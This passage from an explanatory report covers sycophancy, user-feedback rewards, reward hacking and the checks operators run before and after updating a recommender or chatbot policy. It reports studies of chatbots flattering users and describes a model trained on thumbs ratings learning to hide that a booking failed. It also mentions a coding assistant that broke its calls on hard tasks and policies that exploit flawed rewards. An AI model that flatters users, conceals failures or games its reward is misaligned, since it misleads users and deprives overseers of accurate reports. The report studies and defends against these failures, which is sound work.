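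Other evidence suggests that flattery is neither always harmful nor always popular. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people making decisions about matters such as investments, donations and forecasts. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 surveyed experts, 82% had predicted that they would move further apart, as they should have if people simply absorbed the chatbot's slant.

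Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts in the answer. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot narrowed the differences between people's choices less, but those choices were no further apart than without a chatbot. Users found this version less useful and enjoyable, so in this setting ratings would have discouraged more flattery.

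The studies covered different topics and made different comparisons. People in a dispute want to hear that they were right, while people making an investment also want to choose well. The extra flattery was also added to a chatbot that was already sycophantic, perhaps as much as users like. Whether more flattery increases approval therefore depends on the subject and on how flattering the model already is.

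### How much of the problem comes from feedback?

Even if users sometimes reward flattery, models may learn it before they are trained on user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly when a model learns from general text and example answers, before any training on people's preferences. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if 30% of a model's answers flatter the user but 45% of its top-scoring answers do, selecting the top scorers raises the share to 45%.

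Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often people prefer the more agreeable answer. They used three public datasets and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less so:

| Who chose the answer | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
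|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in the role of users (HH-RLHF) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Real users (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Across the data as a whole, the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude. But in the Chatbot Arena data, which most resemble live feedback because people vote on answers to their own questions, the preference was strongest for invalid claims about moral and personal matters. That category may be small, so the figure is uncertain. This finding fits AI researcher John Schulman's remark, quoted by Lambert, that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer.

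Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, the same researchers had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness. Some of the rules rewarded answers for validating the user's views. A small model trained with 20 sets of such rules agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to increase such agreement.

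They also tested 14 chatbots on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so sycophancy is avoidable but still common in some models. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. The tests included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, but none of the newest models from late 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies and did not find that newer ones tended to be more sycophantic.

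### What user feedback is good for

Users bring problems that test writers don't think of, and they often notice when an answer fails. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked two models to improve the original answers, with and without the user's comment. With the comment, the share of revisions that fixed the problem rose from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one.

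Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers counted a problem as fixed if the revision did what the user had asked. Their automated scoring of these cases also agreed only weakly with human checks. A cleaner test used 2,000 answers with deliberately inserted errors, such as a database command that deletes every account instead of only inactive ones. In that test, simulated comments raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for the stronger model and from 43% to 78% for the weaker one.

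AI judges often missed these improvements. In the real conversations where the stronger model fixed the problem only when given the user's comment, the judge preferred the corrected answer 34% of the time. A developer who relied only on such a judge might wrongly conclude that user feedback is useless.

The comments still need sorting, because only 48% contained a correction that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong, and the model shouldn't give everyone vegan recipes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models directly on such follow-up messages and gives almost no weight to replies unrelated to the previous answer. That filters out changes of subject, but it may not filter out an approving reply to a flattering answer, because that reply is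 related to the answer.

The evidence is strongest for using feedback to find and correct specific faults, especially when someone can check the correction. Hearts and thumbs can also predict how users will react to a new version, as Meta's tests show. Using them as a reward is riskier. When Meta gave hearts a small weight in the reward, users gave more hearts, but helpfulness fell and nobody has shown that users benefited. The risk is greatest when users can't tell whether the answer is true, or when they want support for a bad decision.

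A thumbs-down can train a chatbot to behave worse even when it marks a real fault. In the booking experiment, users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted that the booking had failed. They had good reason to be unhappy, but the fault was in the booking tool. Using the rating as a reward trains the chatbot to hide the failure, while a developer who investigates the complaint can repair the tool.

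## What should be checked before and after a policy is updated?

An operator needs to run some checks before launch and continue others afterwards, because clickbait, late purchases and discarded failures become visible at different times. Existing data may already show that a proxy favours the wrong arms, but readers who lose patience with a site can take months to leave.

### Five checks before launch

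Lee and colleagues put five checks in a fixed order, so that nobody looks at a policy's estimated gain before its reward has passed the earlier ones:

1. Alignment: do the arms with a higher average reward also have a better target outcome?
2. Need for a contextual policy: does choosing an arm for each user beat giving everyone the best one?
3. Learnability: does the reward arrive often enough for a bandit to learn from it?
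4. Sound intervals: is the estimated gain larger than its true margin of error?
5. Time budget: when will the first trustworthy result arrive?

The alignment check is the arm-level correlation that raised doubts about Thumbtack's same-day reward. None of the checks has a numerical threshold, because a handful of arms is too few to justify one.

A policy that chooses for each user takes substantial resources to run, and it can look useful even when personalization adds nothing. Lee and colleagues simulated five messages whose average outcomes ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 and did not depend on the user. A contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, but only because it avoided the weaker messages. Sending everyone the best message would have beaten random choice by 15%.

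However, in 31% of the runs, the message that did best in the training data was not the best in the evaluation data. Part of the apparent benefit of personalisation may therefore come from not relying on a single message that could be the wrong one. The direct method can also overstate the benefit. With 20 arms, it estimated a benefit of up to 32% in data where personalisation had none, while the doubly robust estimate stayed near or below zero.

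### Rare rewards, misleading intervals and long delays

A batch estimate can show that two rewards lead to the same policy, but not how long a bandit would take to find it. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues compared two rewards that favoured the same arm for every user. The bandit received one after every message and the other after only 10% of messages. Training on the whole log produced the best policy with either reward, so the batch estimate showed a tie.

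The researchers then replayed the log one row at a time. The bandit picked an arm for each row and learned from the row only if its pick matched the logged arm. Early in the replay, the bandit with the frequent reward was ahead by 50 percentage points. (This must be a difference in gain over random choice, since the outcome only ranged from 0.15 to 0.40.) The frequent reward also led throughout a test on the public forest data.

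A replay with five arms uses only about a fifth of the rows, so on real logs Lee and colleagues trust the order of the learning curves but not the size of the gap between them. They recommend using the most frequent reward among those that pass the alignment check.

The loss of rows also limits how small a gain an operator can detect. Suppose a log has 10,000 rows, five equally likely arms and a conversion rate of 10%. A policy that picks one arm for each user will match the logged arm in about 2,000 rows, which gives a 95% margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. An improvement from 10% to 10.5% is smaller than that margin, and reducing the margin to half a point would require a log of about 69,000 rows.

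An incorrect interval can hide this problem. A bootstrap recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the log, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. An analyst might instead compute a margin of error for the average of those results. That margin shrinks as resamples are added, and with 1,000 resamples it is about 32 times too small. At Thumbtack, no candidate reward beat the existing policy once the intervals were correct.

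A pure outcome model can also produce an interval that is too narrow, as the direct method did on the Open Bandit fashion data. In synthetic data, the direct method's error stayed at about 0.10 as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 rows, although its interval was only 0.017 wide. On the forest data, its interval was 67.9% to 68.8%, below the true value of 72.9%.

The time budget is roughly a sum:

$$\text{time to a result}\approx\text{reward delay}+\text{enrolment}+\text{time for the outcome to arrive}$$

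With a 7-day reward, two weeks of enrolment and a 30-day outcome, the first trustworthy result comes after 51 days. More traffic makes smaller effects detectable, but it doesn't shorten the 37 days spent waiting for the reward and the outcome. In a simulation, each day of reward delay shifted the learning curve a day later, and with a 14-day delay the bandit had not converged by day 60.

### The follow-up deployment

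Thumbtack later deployed the reward this protocol had selected. The one-day and 25-day rankings conflicted as predicted, but the overall business result was null. Adding a signal about users' sessions roughly tripled the share of users who gave the bandit something to learn from, but did not change the learned policy.

Lee and colleagues attribute the null result to the messages. All five did about equally well in the segment that produced most conversions, so changing the reward could not have led the policy to a better one. In the one segment where some messages worked better than others, the policy did 43% better than random assignment, which they label an exploratory subgroup result.

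Their explanation is plausible, and it fits their earlier finding that personalisation could add almost nothing at Thumbtack, but they arrived at it after seeing the result. The deployment supports using the protocol to reject bad rewards, but it gives little evidence that the rewards the protocol selects improve the business.

### Staying close to the logging policy

If doubts about the proxy remain, an operator can limit how far the new policy moves from the logging policy, because the proxy's record covers only the logging policy's behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the trade-off of the KL penalty, which keeps the proxy accurate but limits how much the policy can learn.

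Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a bound on the possible harm. They assume that the proxy has a correlation of r > 0 with the target outcome across the situations and actions that a trusted starting policy produces. Here that is the logging policy π₀. Write P(π) and Y(π) for a policy's average proxy reward and target outcome, and σ for their standard deviations across those situations and actions. Then

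$$\frac{Y(\pi)-Y(\pi_0)}{\sigma_Y}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{P(\pi)-P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. When each user gets a single action, it equals the average squared importance weight minus one, so χ² = 1 means that the effective sample size is half the log. The operator can't observe the left side but can raise the right side by maximising

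$$P(\pi)-\sigma_P\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

Suppose the news site shows each headline half the time. Across the four combinations of reader and headline, click rates and return rates have a correlation of 0.94, almost entirely because heavy readers click and return more often. "Always clickbait" raises the click rate from 0.45 to 0.50, but its penalty is 0.07, more than the gain in clicks, so the current mix scores higher on the objective. Under the bound, the return rate can fall by at most 0.0254, and it actually falls by 0.025, from 0.625 to 0.60.

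If the right side of the bound is positive, the target outcome has improved. If no policy makes it positive, the operator can keep the logging policy. The outcome therefore never falls below the logging policy's, as long as r and the other quantities are correct and the new policy takes only actions that the logging policy also took.

This guarantee can make the site reject changes that would improve the outcome. Suppose another headline adds 0.10 clicks and also raises the return rate by 0.05. With the same penalty, the site would reject it. The correct r for that headline is 0.99, which would make the penalty small enough to accept it, but the site can't calculate r without outcomes it doesn't have yet. The method also rules out any action that the logging policy never tried, however good it is. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy improves both the proxy and the outcome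 using actions the logging policy has tried, yet the bound never rises above zero.

For policies that act repeatedly, comparing action probabilities isn't enough. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step resembles the original step by step, but can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The table gives the true reward in three simulations, where higher is better:

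| | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The χ² penalty prevented the collapse in all three. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and an operator couldn't identify that strength in practice.

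Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimise for the worst outcome that a given r permits. If P is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the logging policy, their objective is

$$r\,P(\pi)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P(\pi)^2}$$

In the headline example, this gives a fall of exactly 0.025, so clickbait does the most harm possible with a correlation of 0.94. Liu and colleagues acknowledge there is no principled way to choose r. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still reached situations the starting policy never reached, because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training, and that training it more reduced the problem.

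Sometimes no penalty strength works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested penalties in four small grid games with flawed rewards. In one game, a switch makes rocks that should subtract a point appear to add ten. A penalty worked if it ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe starting policy and one that exploited the flaw. In 9 of 16 combinations of game, policy type and penalty, no strength did so in any of ten runs.

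They propose screening the data instead. When a reward is surprising, their method trains one copy of the system with the new observation and one without. It discards the observation if the copy trained with it scores lower under the system's current value estimate. The method worked well in their games, but it requires initial data free of exploitation and became less reliable as conditions moved away from those data.

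The constraint can also be relaxed as data accumulate, which makes sense if the danger is noise. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a penalty of this kind needed 89% to 97% less interaction data than plain IPS to match the existing ranking system. But if clicks are misleading, collecting more of them doesn't make them more reliable.

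Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, tested two safeguards for ranking updates with simulated users who mostly clicked on irrelevant documents. A penalty that shrank as the log grew let the ranking get much worse. A fixed limit on how much more or less prominent a document could become kept the largest losses to between 10% and 20%. But a fixed limit also blocks improvements when clicks reflect relevance, so an operator has to decide which risk is greater.

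### Keeping a comparison after launch

Launching a policy to everyone removes the data that could show whether the launch was a mistake. To avoid this, the operator can keep choosing arms at random for a small share of decisions, as Thumbtack did for 10% of its traffic. If random choice converts 9% of users and the policy converts 10%, randomizing 10% of traffic lowers overall conversion by 0.1 percentage points. The operator then has correct propensities and outcomes for every arm, and can measure each arm's delays and repeat the alignment check.

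Lee and colleagues describe repeating that check as only a coarse guard against drift. When the news site switched to clickbait and refitted its index, the weight of a click hardly changed even though returns had fallen. The site should therefore also compare its forecast with the actual return rate. The old index predicted a rate of 0.671 after the switch, but a month later the rate was 0.60.

Seasonal changes or a competitor could also explain that gap, but a long-run holdout can rule them out. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that validating a surrogate index requires some long experiments. Even one or a few such experiments can test an index. If a site with 10 million users holds back 1% of them, it can measure the effect on a 60% return rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. A relative loss of 0.3%, as in Microsoft's test of worse search results, would lower that rate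 by only about 0.18 points, which is too little for this holdout to detect.

Companies often keep adding changes to the new version during a holdout, so the comparison measures only their combined effect and can't identify a harmful one. Experiments that enrol people when they visit include too many active users and miss those who stay away, so it is better to assign a holdout from the full list of accounts.

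The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent party audit them. It also proposes measuring harm to at-risk groups, which would help detect harm that affects too few users to change the average. Nobody has yet shown how much harm these measures would prevent.

### Guardrails and missing rewards

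A guardrail is a metric that a change must not damage, such as the return rate in a test meant to raise clicks. A small test misses most declines, even large ones, so finding no significant decline isn't enough. In a non-inferiority test, the change passes only if the data rule out a decline larger than a margin chosen in advance. With a return rate of 60% and a margin of one percentage point, a harmless change needs about 30,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

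*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends testing for deterioration as well. If the interval for the change in returns runs from −0.8 to −0.2 points, the update passes with a one-point margin but has clearly done some harm, which suggests the margin was too generous.

A guardrail adds little if it uses the same signal as the reward, as happened with OpenAI's thumbs ratings. Surveys are one alternative. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that platforms already survey some users about their feeds and use the responses to predict other users' answers. But survey answers are scarcer than clicks and can be biased.

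Operators should also count the rewards that never reached the log. Comparing the number of tasks started with the number of rows in the log would have revealed the problem with the coding assistant that broke its calls on hard tasks. If the ranking of two policies depends on how the operator counts missing rows, someone should read a sample of those rows before launch. Counting missing rewards separately for each arm can also show whether one offer causes more people to turn off tracking.

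### Which check can detect which failure

In this table, the outcome window is the time the target outcome takes to arrive, such as 30 days for a conversion.

| Check | Misaligned proxy | Unmodelled delay | Manipulated signal | Slow harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm-level correlation in old data | Before launch | No | Only if the old policy did it too | Only if it appears within the outcome window |
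| Conversions by age of row, for each arm | No | Before launch, for arms already in use | No | No |
| Count of missing rewards | No | At once, if the log marks rewards as pending | Hours to days, if rows disappear | Only if users opt out of tracking |
| Guardrails in an A/B test | Days to weeks, if a guardrail tracks the outcome better | No | Days to weeks, if the guardrail has another source | Rarely within two weeks |
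| Random slice of decisions | One outcome window | One outcome window | One outcome window, if the outcome has another source | No |
| Long-run holdout | One outcome window | One outcome window | One outcome window, if the outcome has another source | Months to years |

The random slice can't detect slow harm because the same people also see the policy's other choices. A reader who gets a random headline on one visit in ten gets the policy's headline on the other nine, so if the policy's headlines erode trust, the reader becomes less likely to return after either kind. Detecting this harm requires a group of users who stay on the old version.

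Even a holdout would miss some manipulation. If a platform's target outcome is users' later approval, the recommender that led Bob to believe conspiracy theories passes every check in the table, because Bob now approves of what it recommended.

### When to roll back

The operator should write the rollback rules before launch and keep the previous policy ready to run. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring the target outcome and setting the length of the initial learning period in advance, so nobody can choose a convenient starting point afterwards.

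A rule that withdraws a policy after any bad day will withdraw good policies. If an operator tests an ineffective change ten times at even intervals, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. An early decline can also be real but temporary. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos lowered watch time at first but later raised it, so a rule based on three weeks of watch time would have reversed the change.

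Missing rows and broken tools justify an immediate rollback because the evidence is clear within hours. For retention, it is better to set a decision date after the outcome window ends, and to roll back earlier only if the drop in retention is too large to be noise. Testers' concerns can also justify stopping a release, as OpenAI concluded after releasing its sycophantic update.

Users may not return to their old habits after a rollback, as the Bing bug showed. The log also still contains rewards recorded under the withdrawn policy, so the operator should mark those rows and correct or exclude any faulty rewards before training the next version.
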